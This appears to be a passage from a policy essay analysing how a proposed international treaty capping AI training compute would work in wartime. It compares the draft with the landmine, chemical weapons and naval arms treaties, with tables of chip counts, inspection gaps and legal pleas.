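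A would have to show that the cap was incompatible with its defence, not just that a bigger model would be useful. But an army that still has its existing models, aircraft and artillery can usually go on fighting. If the plea succeeded, A could suspend the cap but would remain a party, and the cap would apply again once the need had passed. Article 14 does not settle what would then happen to the bigger model.

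A plea of changed circumstances is also more plausible under the plain draft than under the strict one, but A would normally have to give three months' notice under the Vienna Convention, and any objection would lead to a dispute. Withdrawal is slower but more certain. If A gives notice on the day of the invasion, the treaty stops binding it six months later, whether or not the war has ended.

| A's plea | Strict draft | Plain draft |
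|---|---|---|
| Military necessity | Fails | Fails |
| General necessity | Excluded by the wording | Arguable, but the conditions are hard to meet |
| Self-defence | Permits fighting, not training above the cap | A's best plea |
| Fundamental change of circumstances | Nearly closed | Arguable, normally after three months' notice |
| Withdrawal | Frozen until the war ends, unless A left in time | Takes effect after six months |

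The strict wording therefore rules out or nearly rules out four of the five pleas. The fifth, military necessity, would have failed even without it. The loss of these pleas matters mostly to officials, judges and allies who care whether an act is lawful, and no court may ever hear the case. Zavorotko and Plotnikov repeat the law professor Duncan Hollis's question about Ukraine, "who will seek to hold Ukraine responsible". A could ask the same about itself, and its friends might be just as reluctant to punish the victim of an invasion.

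Ukraine's mines mostly endanger people on its own territory, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a large enough training run in A would endanger people everywhere. The other parties would therefore have much more reason to stop A than to stop Ukraine. Under the MIRI draft's rule on Protective Actions, the partners A had expected to help it against B might instead bomb A's data centre.

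### The pressure that remains

None of this wording affects B's lead. If B's model helps it to win, A's government will feel the disadvantage every day of the war, and under the strict draft it must choose between a secret breach, an open breach and possible defeat. A secret breach would take little more than a day of computing. An open breach, announced as Ukraine announced its suspension, would at least let the other parties know what to expect.

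Drafters could reduce the pressure by promising to help members that are attacked. Article X of the chemical convention, for example, lets a party request assistance and protection if someone uses or threatens to use chemical weapons against it. Ukraine's letters of 2016 and 2018 asked the landmine convention's members for a solution to a comparable problem. Zavorotko and Plotnikov regard the lack of an answer as one reason Ukrainians lost patience with the treaty.

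The most useful help for A would be to slow B down. If the treaty's members controlled the supply of AI chips, they could deny chips to B before the war and help A find and disable the ones B already had. That would shorten B's lead without raising anyone's cap. But governments at peace would have to take sides against B, possibly at the risk of joining the war, and some would hesitate to sign a treaty that committed them to that.

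## Could an AI treaty allow small exceptions, as the landmine ban does?

Drafters could also ease the pressure on a state at war by writing a narrow exception into the ban itself. Article 3 of the landmine convention contains a retention exception, which lets a party keep or transfer a small number of anti-personnel mines, despite the ban in Article 1, to develop ways of finding, clearing and destroying mines and to train people in them. Mine-detection dogs have to learn the smell of real explosive, and engineers need to test detectors and armoured clearance vehicles on live mines.

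A party may keep only "the minimum number absolutely necessary" for this work. The article gives no figure, so each government decides what it needs. During the 1997 negotiations, several diplomats said they meant hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. Article 7 requires each party to report every year to the UN Secretary-General how many mines of each type it has kept and which institutions hold them. No inspectorate checks the reports. The exception also applies in wartime, when a country may need it more because it has more mines to clear.

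### What the parties have kept

At first, many governments interpreted "minimum" loosely. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research (Article 3)* (2021), 88 parties initially kept 1,177,703 mines, an average of more than 13,000 each. By June 2021 they had destroyed 88 per cent of those mines. The 2020 edition found 65 parties holding a total of 152,048 mines.

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the latest count, lists 62 parties with retained mines. Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000, and another 21 states held more than 1,000 each. Finland left the convention in January 2026, so on these figures Bangladesh is now the largest holder among the parties. Few governments give up their last retained mines. UNODA (2025) named only Angola as having done so since the review conference of November 2024, and Angola had just 511 left.

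As of 2021, seven parties had never reported using any of their retained mines. Djibouti and Togo had held theirs since 2003, Nigeria since 2004 and Cape Verde since 2009, while Oman, Burundi and Sri Lanka had declared theirs more recently. It is hard to see how a mine left unused for 18 years can be "absolutely necessary" for training. But some of these stocks were tiny. Togo had 436 mines in 2020, and Burundi had four.

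### Why the exceptions have not undone the bans

The retained mines are too few to matter in a war. At one mine per metre, Finland's old training stock of about 12,000 mines would cover 12 kilometres of its roughly 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. Finland plans to make a million mines, more than 80 times that stock. Poland wants almost 15 million, according to The National, which is nearly a hundred times the total that the 65 parties with retained mines held in 2020. Finland had one of the two largest training stocks in the convention and still had to leave to get enough mines to fight with.

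Ukraine's case also suggests that the exception was not the weak point. The convention gave Ukraine until 1 June 2010 to destroy its old Soviet stockpile. It missed the deadline and kept millions of mines, which *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the yearly survey by campaigners against mines and cluster munitions, describes as available for use. Human Rights Watch attributes rockets that scattered mines in the Kharkiv region to Ukrainian forces, and the rockets' markings date them to 1986. Ukraine could use these weapons because it had not finished destroying its stockpile on time.

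The permitted use also helps to counter the weapon, since deminers train on live mines to learn to clear those laid by others. Article 3(6) of the cluster munitions convention copies the landmine wording but is somewhat wider, letting parties acquire cluster munitions as well as keep them and adding the development of countermeasures to the permitted uses. In return, Article 3(8) requires a yearly report on each party's planned and actual use of the munitions. Such a report would make an unused stock like Togo's harder to justify.

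Schedule 1 of the chemical convention lists the chemicals most suited to war, such as sarin and mustard gas. A party may hold no more than one tonne of these in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. A party that makes them must make most of them in a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Inspectors visit this facility and check its records. The convention allows smaller amounts elsewhere, such as up to 10 kilograms a year at a protective-research site.

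The convention's one-tonne limit removes a military option, because an army with so little could not fight a chemical war for long. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined. A tonne of nerve agent is still dangerous. In 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. The convention therefore relies on inspections and guards to keep the remaining agents from being stolen or misused.

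These exceptions work partly because people can count mines and weigh chemicals. But under Article 7 of the landmine convention, states report on their own mines, and their reports may be incomplete. Ukraine reported in April 2025 that it did not produce anti-personnel mines, yet one Ukrainian group had been raising money on social media since late 2024 for parts to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers.

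### Carve-outs for training

Several provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues could work as exceptions to its training limits. Under Article IV(4), for example, the Technical Body can grant "carveouts" from the cap for safety evaluations, medicine, vehicles and anything else its head considers safe. A carveout can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

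None of the weapons treaties has an exception this open. The article sets no upper limit on the size or number of permitted runs, and its last category depends on one official's judgment, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. But supervision is much closer than under the landmine convention. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code, give officials access to the training data and estimate the total computation. Inspectors confirm that the code uses only approved methods, and the Technical Body can demand copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

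Among the named purposes, only safety evaluation resembles mine clearance. Testers can do most of their work by running a model, which the draft allows anyway, but sometimes they need to train it further to see what a malicious user could make it do. A researcher might also want to build a dangerous system deliberately to learn how to control it. The protective purpose is less reassuring there than it is for mines, because the harm from an accident might not be limited to people nearby, as it is with a mine.

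The risk of a carve-out for civilian uses such as medicine and vehicles depends on what else the model can do. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins is of little use to military planners. A large language model trained on medical papers and the usual broad range of other text could probably also write software and summarise intelligence reports. An army could adapt it with a little further training. If the carve-out had allowed a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the draft's ordinary ceiling on further training would let the army use another 1 per cent of that.

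### How fast an exempt site could break the cap

Article VII(5) lets the Technical Body accept lighter checks at sensitive military data centres. An army that ran its existing models on captured documents or battle plans would be unlikely to show everything to foreign inspectors, so a provision like this may be needed to get any army to agree. The added risk depends mainly on how many chips the site has.

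The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit format that the draft uses as its standard. Sixteen of these chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about 632,000 seconds, or just over seven days, to perform 10^22 operations. The other figures below use the same calculation, which assumes that every chip always runs at full speed.

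| H100 chips at the site | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (limit on training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours |

Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down. At 40 per cent of full speed, a site with 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and one with 10,000 would need about three days. Scher and colleagues get the same seven days and two years for 16 chips by assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does about twice as fast, and are busy half the time. They call those assumptions "realistic but optimistic".

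Even the slower figures leave little time for anyone to notice. Parties must update their registers of chips every 90 days, and between updates 1,000 chips at full speed could do nearly eight times the computation that the cap allows. The register would list the chips but not what they had been used for. At the 2025 price in the draft, 1,000 chips cost about $31 million, well under the price of a modern fighter aircraft, so almost any defence ministry could afford such a site.

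For a site to need a year to reach the cap, it could have only about 32 chips, too few to be much use to a large army. A military exception for any bigger site would therefore have to keep the checks that distinguish training from running a model and relax only those that reveal what the model is working on. Inspectors might examine the cables between the machines and the pattern of power use without reading any files. It is uncertain whether such methods could satisfy a suspicious enemy.

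### Chips outside the monitored sites

The draft's closest equivalent to the landmine allowance is its exemption for small clusters. Article V lets clusters stay outside the monitored sites if they have no more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues justify this limit partly by what inspectors can find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They suggest that officials might later have to lower the limit to eight chips.

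An exception for activity that inspectors cannot detect can turn out to be very large. The draft's commentary mentions the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because other states found them hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued them for more than 25 years.

A 16-chip limit leaves a much smaller loophole, but it applies to each cluster, not to the country as a whole. If 1,000 owners in one country each had 16 chips, a government at war could requisition 16,000 of them. Once connected, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours at full speed. The draft forbids parties to combine small clusters or break up large ones to escape the rule, and Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to remain outside the monitored sites. The chemical convention's one-tonne limit avoids this problem because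 it covers everything a state holds. An AI treaty could likewise cap the total number of unmonitored chips in each country.

Chips are at least as easy to count as mines. The register lists their serial numbers where these are available, parties must give 14 days' notice before moving any monitored chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. But a chip, unlike a mine that a deminer detonates, keeps working for years. The amount of computation that an allowance of chips permits therefore grows with time, so a limit on their number has to account for how long a war might last.

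Inspectors also can't tell from a chip what its owner will use it for. Landmine campaigners face a similar problem with the Soviet-designed MON-50, which throws steel fragments in one direction. The convention allows it if a soldier sets it off by remote command but bans it if a tripwire does, so a party may own any number for the legal use. Inspecting a depot would reveal little about how the army planned to set them off.

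### The safest exception to grant

An exception for existing models would be the safest. Their abilities are at least partly known, and people have already used many of them without disaster. A ban on keeping models that are already public would be unenforceable. The exception would also be the easiest for countries at war to accept, because it would give armies something useful and require no inspections. Miotti's broader treaty, which would ban the possession of models above its limit, would need an exception like this to work.

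The landmine ban's approach of allowing a small number would not work for models. Removing a mine from a depot leaves one fewer there, but anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them exactly onto a portable drive and leave the original in place. A rule that let an army keep five copies would be meaningless because nobody could show that it had no more. This hardly matters for existing models, since the treaty would be permitting something already widespread. The theft of an unpublished model would remain a danger, as it is now.

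The exception should cover the model as it stood on the day the treaty took effect. Further training can change it considerably, and an unchecked site with 1,000 chips could reach the draft's limit on such training in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues do not count prompting as training, since it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Engineers could therefore still improve an old model's performance by changing its instructions and the software around it. Governments that delayed signing would also exempt more capable models.

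An exception for chips is reasonably safe if it sets a small limit on the whole country's total and takes account of how long the chips can run. It becomes dangerous somewhere between a few dozen chips and a thousand, and a military data centre would probably have far more than that.

Permission to train above the cap is the riskiest exception, because it can create a new model that outlasts the reason for the exception. Smallpox is a better guide here than landmines, since a virus, like a trained model, can be multiplied from a single sample. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments agreed to keep the remaining virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which the World Health Organization inspects. That arrangement relies on having few places to guard, however many vials each holds. It has not been perfect. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of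 the virus in a storeroom near Washington.

A treaty could likewise allow training above the cap only at one or two sites under international guard, as the chemical convention does with its single small-scale facility. It could limit the computation used each year and forbid removing the finished model from the site. Doctors elsewhere could send questions to a medical model without having a copy. But a government at war would be under great pressure to seize any such site on its territory, and returning the site would not undo the breach once the government had copied the model. The sites would therefore have to be in countries unlikely to be at war, and the permission to train would have to lapse if war reached them.

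## Can duties to report, test and admit inspectors be kept in wartime?

A guarded training site, like the rest of a compute cap, protects a treaty only while inspectors have access. The cap is an outcome obligation, a duty defined by a result, because it forbids training runs above a certain size. Reporting chips, submitting models for tests and admitting inspectors are process obligations, duties to carry out steps.

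International lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. As the law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* explains, a state breaks an obligation of conduct if it fails to use every means it has to pursue a goal, while an obligation of result requires a specific outcome. This distinction differs from the one between process and outcome, because a duty to follow a process can be an obligation of result. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (July 2025) gives an example from the Paris Agreement, under which each party writes a national plan for limiting its emissions. The court held that preparing, communicating and maintaining the plan is an obligation of result, while carrying it out is an obligation of conduct, which it measured by a stringent standard of due diligence.

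A duty to file paperwork can therefore be the stricter one. A state that must renew a register of its chips every 90 days is in breach on the 91st day if it has not done so, however hard its officials tried. The judges also wrote, in the text circulated by the United Nations, that the distinction between duties to achieve a result and duties to make an effort is useful but not necessarily "impermeable". Drafters who care about the difference should say which kind they mean.

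An obligation of conduct can hold in war because it requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, not to succeed. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica because it had not used those means. The climate opinion likewise treats a state's capabilities as a key factor in how much diligence it owes. A duty of this kind becomes lighter as war weakens a state, without anyone having to suspend the treaty.

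### What a cap asks of a government

The cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues binds each state and its companies, and later articles require each party to prove that both have complied.

A government can always comply with a ban on training large models by doing nothing. No invasion, power cut or shortage of staff can force it to train one, though it might lose the war by abstaining.

To stop companies from developing forbidden AI, a state needs a working regulator, with officials who read chip sales records and police who can enter a building. War takes staff from the regulator and may destroy its files. It also gives governments powers they lack in peacetime, such as requisitioning chips or cutting off a data centre's electricity, so some would control their companies better than before. But a government that loses a province to an invader cannot regulate anyone there. Under the draft,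 each party "prohibits and prevents" forbidden development, which reads like an obligation of result. A promise to take all feasible measures would better fit a state under invasion.

Proving compliance requires inspectors on a state's territory, and either side in a war can keep them out or kill them. The Vienna Convention's rule on impossibility would seldom help a state that failed to provide this proof, since the state could usually still do so once the fighting moved on. Force majeure, an excuse in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, fits better. It covers an irresistible force that makes performance materially impossible, and the commentary's examples include a state's loss of control over part of its territory and the devastation of an area by another state's military operations. A government whose data centre lies behind enemy lines would not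 be at fault for failing to show it to inspectors.

However, a state cannot plead force majeure if it has assumed the risk of the situation. If it had promised to admit inspectors "under any circumstances", an opponent could argue that it had assumed the risk of war. An absolute clause on inspection might therefore deprive states of this excuse for the duty where they would need it most.

### A register that doubles as a target list

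The danger that an enemy will use the Article V register to choose targets is greatest in a war with the United States or China, because Article X requires the Technical Body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both countries. A country at war with either would be sending its enemy the addresses of its data centres every 90 days, through the Technical Body. If the United States and China were at war with each other, each would already have the other's list.

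Armies have begun to attack data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Several Emirati banks reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did computing work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for giving the region's data centres a military use. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of an Iranian strategy of responding to military strength with economic harm.

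In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Whether or not it did, Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026).

A strike also hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on the night of 5 April. The Iranian agency Fars said the centre supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services, according to News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). The university's president said it had spent two years training Persian-language models and that the enemy wanted to deny Iran the technology, according to Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026). Satellite pictures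 confirm damage to a campus building, but not what was inside it or why it was bombed. The United States and Israel say their campaign targeted capabilities linked to the war.

None of these attackers needed a treaty register. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that large data centres are hard to hide. The register would help attackers more with sites of a few hundred chips, which spies may not find on their own. It would also show them which buildings hold AI chips, because Article V asks parties to avoid housing those chips with ordinary servers. That separation would also help protect civilians, since a bomb on a building full of AI chips would be less likely to cut off a bank.

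Officials must certify the destruction of every broken chip, so after a strike the bombed state would have to let inspectors count the wreckage. Its next update to the register could then show the attacker what had survived.

Two more provisions of the draft are written for peacetime. Article X forbids deliberate concealment that impedes other parties' satellites and similar surveillance, so an army that hid a data centre under netting to protect it from drones might be in breach. Article V requires sites to be accessible to inspectors, for example by being within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian traffic when Russia invaded in 2022, so inspectors would have to enter by road or rail and might not reach a site in the east of the country in 12 hours.

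The 14-day notice requirement for moving chips is more flexible. In an emergency, a party may move them for safety or security reasons and report the transfer "as soon as practicable", after which officials check that it happened as described. A government could move its chips away from an advancing army without breaking the treaty, but others would not know where the chips were until it reported the move.

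### Inspectors in three wars

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. Within days the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost the signal from its monitoring equipment there and at Chernobyl. On 1 September its director general, Rafael Grossi, led a team across the front line to the plant, and the agency kept experts there for years afterwards. Their access depended on the Russian occupiers. When Ukraine alleged in July 2023 that there were explosives on the roofs of two reactors, the experts waited about a month for access to the roofs, and found none. In December 2024 a drone wrecked an agency car on the road to the plant. Early the next year fighting delayed a change of team, and the replacements came through Russian-held territory, over Ukraine's protests.

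The mission survived partly because both sides had reason to fear a meltdown and neither gave away much military information by admitting it. With an AI data centre that was helping an army to fight, the two sides would have no such shared fear, and admitting inspectors would give away much more military information.

Inspectors from the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, worked in Syria during its civil war. By late October 2013 they had visited 21 of the 23 sites the government had declared, and they judged the other two too dangerous to visit. They checked one of these by giving Syrian personnel sealed cameras that recorded the time and place of each picture. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, more than four months late.

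On 27 May 2014, a team investigating suspected chlorine attacks in Syria set out for the town of Kafr Zeita. Despite a local truce, a roadside bomb hit the lead vehicle, and gunmen fired on the convoy and briefly held some of the inspectors. The whole team survived, and by interviewing witnesses outside Syria it still concluded, with high confidence, that chlorine had been used repeatedly. A forbidden training run may be harder to investigate this way, because only a few technicians might know about it.

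Iran is the closest parallel to a data centre dispute, because the attackers bombed the places that inspectors were supposed to check. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel attacked before they could visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned the deal after UN sanctions returned.

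Inspectors visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but they have not seen the bombed ones for more than sixteen months. The last confirmed figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kilograms, which the agency thinks would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Its board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for non-compliance.

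Two days after the press reported these findings, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspected the agency wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked. His suspicion may be a pretext, but a government with nothing to hide would have the same worry about inspections of its wrecked chips.

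Force majeure would excuse little of this. Rubble and unexploded bombs may have closed some tunnels for a time, but Gharibabadi was setting conditions for access, which implies that Iran could open at least some of the sites if it chose.

### Rules written for wartime

The failed Cairo deal suggests that states should agree on wartime inspection before a war, as they did long ago for prisoners of war. Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 gives neutral representatives the right to visit prisoners wherever they are held. A government may stop the visits only for "reasons of imperative military necessity", as an exceptional and temporary measure. Other articles require each side to report the names of those it has captured. These are process obligations, and they exist only because of war. States often fail to meet them, and the Red Cross has not reached all the prisoners in the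 war between Russia and Ukraine, but nobody argues that the outbreak of fighting ended them.

An AI treaty could allow similar delays. For nuclear material, a delay is tolerable up to a point because an unmonitored stockpile does not grow unless somebody enriches more, but unmonitored chips can keep computing. The table below shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, running at their 16-bit speed, it would take to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP during gaps of different lengths.

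| Time without a check | Chips needed at full speed | Chips needed at 40 per cent of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (the draft's notice for moving chips) | 840 | 2,100 |
| 30 days (roughly the wait for the roofs at Zaporizhzhia) | 390 | 980 |
| 90 days (the draft's interval between registers) | 130 | 330 |
| 16 months (the gap so far at Iran's bombed sites) | 24 | 60 |

Postponing an inspection by 90 days would therefore be fairly safe at a site with 100 chips but unsafe at one with 10,000. A wartime rule could let small sites go unvisited for three months while keeping inspectors at the large ones.

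Governments could delay reports more safely than visits. A government at war could lodge its register under seal with a neutral state, to be opened when the fighting stopped, instead of sending it to Washington and Beijing. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The hash would not prove that the register was true, but it would stop officials from rewriting it undetected to fit whatever inspectors found after the war. The treaty should also require governments to keep copies of computing records abroad. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that the strikes in the Gulf have permanently destroyed some customers' data. A government that lost its training logs this way could not prove that it had complied, and one that had broken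 the treaty could falsely claim to have lost them.

Remote checks would keep foreign inspectors out of danger. Cameras and seals are routine in nuclear inspection, and the sealed cameras in Syria show that a state can gather evidence on an inspector's behalf. But the signal can fail, as it did at Zaporizhzhia. For chips, Scher and colleagues think that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that reliable monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop.

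Until then, inspectors could make a site harder to misuse before they left. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could replace the cables with slow ones and seal the equipment. The army could go on using its existing models. A government could restore the fast connections, but it would have to obtain and install the equipment, and returning inspectors would probably notice the broken seals. This seems better than the draft's rule, which would require a country at war to switch off any hardware that officials could no longer verify.

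Neutral monitors could replace the Americans and Chinese at sites belonging to their enemies, but they would need a rule that they report only whether a site has complied, in place of the draft's unfiltered sharing. Testing would need the same rule. Under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models that others trained, but Article X gives the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, which might include the copies of models that the Technical Body can demand. An army that had trained a model on captured documents would want that contradiction resolved before handing over a copy. It could also train nothing above the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP until the war ended, leaving nothing new to test.

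It is uncertain who would volunteer as monitors, because they would be working in buildings that one side had reason to bomb. They would also need enough technical skill to tell training from ordinary use, and both sides would have to trust them.

### Whether an unchecked cap could be trusted

Sceptics can reply that, even with such rules, governments will not trust a cap that nobody can check in war, however absolute its wording. Each would assume that the other was training in secret and would feel foolish for holding back.

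Some unchecked promises have survived major wars. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, yet Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, partly because each expected retaliation in kind. But a gas attack is obvious to its victims, while a forbidden training run has no victims to report it, and the enemy may learn of it only once the new model is in use. In that respect it is more like the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which is a more worrying precedent.

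The sceptics overstate how much monitoring would be lost in wartime, because outsiders can often tell whether a large data centre is running, though not so easily what it is computing. Governments spy on each other more during wars, and a data centre with 100,000 chips gives off heat and draws a great deal of power. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged Iranian nuclear plants, a judgement presumably based on satellite pictures.

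The value of wartime rules therefore depends on who is fighting. If a country with a few thousand chips went to war, sealed cables and a handful of neutral monitors might satisfy everyone else. But the United States and China have data centres that could pass the cap within hours, so if they fought each other, even a short interruption in monitoring would leave each unsure whether the other was complying. An absolute clause would not remove that doubt. Their restraint would then depend on espionage and on whether each believed the forbidden systems were too dangerous to build.

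A treaty should also say what follows when compliance can no longer be verified. Libnanews writes of Iran that a failure to verify is a gap in control, not evidence that anyone has diverted uranium. The draft allows Protective Actions, including air strikes, only on credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. It should state that inspections missed during a war are not such evidence. Otherwise, one country might bomb a state's data centres because another country was keeping inspectors out.

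## How did treaties on warships, aviation and nuclear energy provide for war?

Treaties that limit the quantity of arms or regulate a useful technology have rarely contained absolute clauses. They have usually let a state at war suspend its duties, or exempted its armed forces entirely, and kept only a few rules in force during the fighting.

### The battleship limits of 1922

The nearest precedent for a compute cap is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. Like a cap, it set limits that applied regardless of the owner's intentions. Battle fleets would eventually be limited to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of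 Armaments*, reported that the United States would give up thirty large warships, including fifteen unfinished ones on which it had already spent $332 million.

Article XXII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) let a party suspend its obligations during a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence. The party had to notify the others that the emergency required this, but nobody could review its judgment. The remaining parties would then consult about changing the limits among themselves. If they failed to agree, each could suspend too, even while at peace. After the war, all five would meet to consider what changes the treaty needed. Salmond presumed that the article covered wars between parties as well as wars with outsiders.

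Two duties remained in force during any suspension. Article XIII forbade the parties to turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except for a few hulls they could convert into aircraft carriers. Article XVII forbade a party at war to use warships that its shipyards were building for another country or had built but not yet delivered.

The text gives no reason for Article XIII, but the slow pace of scrapping may explain it. A party had six months to disarm a condemned ship and eighteen to destroy it, so old battleships would still have been afloat if war had broken out in the first year and a half. Some hulls would last much longer, because each party could keep one as a gunnery target, and France and Italy could each keep two as training ships. Without Article XIII, a government that expected war would have had a reason to scrap slowly and treat its training ships as a reserve.

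Under the London treaty of 1930, Japan kept the battlecruiser *Hiei* as a training ship, with part of its guns and armour removed. After the limits expired at the end of 1936, Japan rebuilt *Hiei* as a fighting ship, and it escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. Article XIII could protect the bargain during a wartime suspension of the treaty, but not after the treaty ended.

Article XVII protected foreign customers from having their warships seized by the state building them. Britain had done this eight years earlier, in August 1914, when it took two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. Public anger there helped Germany win the Ottomans as an ally. The article also stopped a party from building extra warships under a customer's name and taking them over when war began. Since the duty applied only to a state at war, a right to suspend it in war would have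 made it meaningless.

Neither duty stopped a state at war from building as many new ships as it could afford, and Salmond counted the surviving rules as "minor details". He described the treaty's main purpose as financial, to end ruinous competition in peacetime. He thought it limited only the weapons that states could prepare in peace and left them free to fight with whatever their wealth could provide. He did see one security benefit in ending a naval race, because such a race tempts a country to strike a growing rival before it is too late.

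### Absolute wording signed on the same day

On 6 February 1922 the same five governments signed a second treaty, on submarines and poison gas, which treated war in the opposite way. A submarine had to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in safety before sinking it, and had to let the ship go if it could not. In Salmond's summary, submarines were "not, under any circumstances, exempt" from these rules. He wrote that the treaty expressly rejected the plea of necessity by which Germany had justified its sinkings in the First World War. The five also agreed among themselves not to use submarines against merchant shipping at all, and not to use poison gas.

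The negotiators used absolute wording for the rules on how navies fight and let the limits on how many ships a navy could own lapse in war. The second treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but its ban on gas reappeared in the Geneva Protocol three years later.

The London treaty of 1930 used both approaches. Under Article 1, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers agreed not to begin any replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. Part IV restated the rule that submarines must put a merchant ship's crew in safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The limits on shipbuilding expired at the end of 1936, but Part IV had no time limit. A protocol of November 1936 opened the submarine rules to other countries, and Germany joined that month.

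Germany broke the submarine rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, when a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning. It soon abandoned the rules altogether. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the British and American navies had done much the same.

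The ban on gas held up much better between Germany and the Western Allies than the submarine rules did. A submarine that surfaces to check a ship's papers gives up concealment, its main advantage, and an armed merchant ship can sink it. Obeying the rules therefore meant giving up most of the submarine's value against shipping, while armies lost less by giving up gas. The submarine rules are a good precedent for people who doubt that an absolute clause could hold for AI.

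### The looser clause of 1936

Japan left the negotiations for a new naval treaty, and only the United States, France, Britain and several of its dominions signed it on 25 March 1936. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size and guns of each type of ship but not total tonnage. It also required the parties to tell one another about a new warship at least four months before work on it began.

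Its war clause, Article 24, was looser than Article XXII, which had exempted Articles XIII and XVII from suspension. A party at war could suspend "any or all" of its obligations if it considered that its naval needs required this. It had to tell the others promptly which obligations it was suspending, and they could then consult and suspend in turn.

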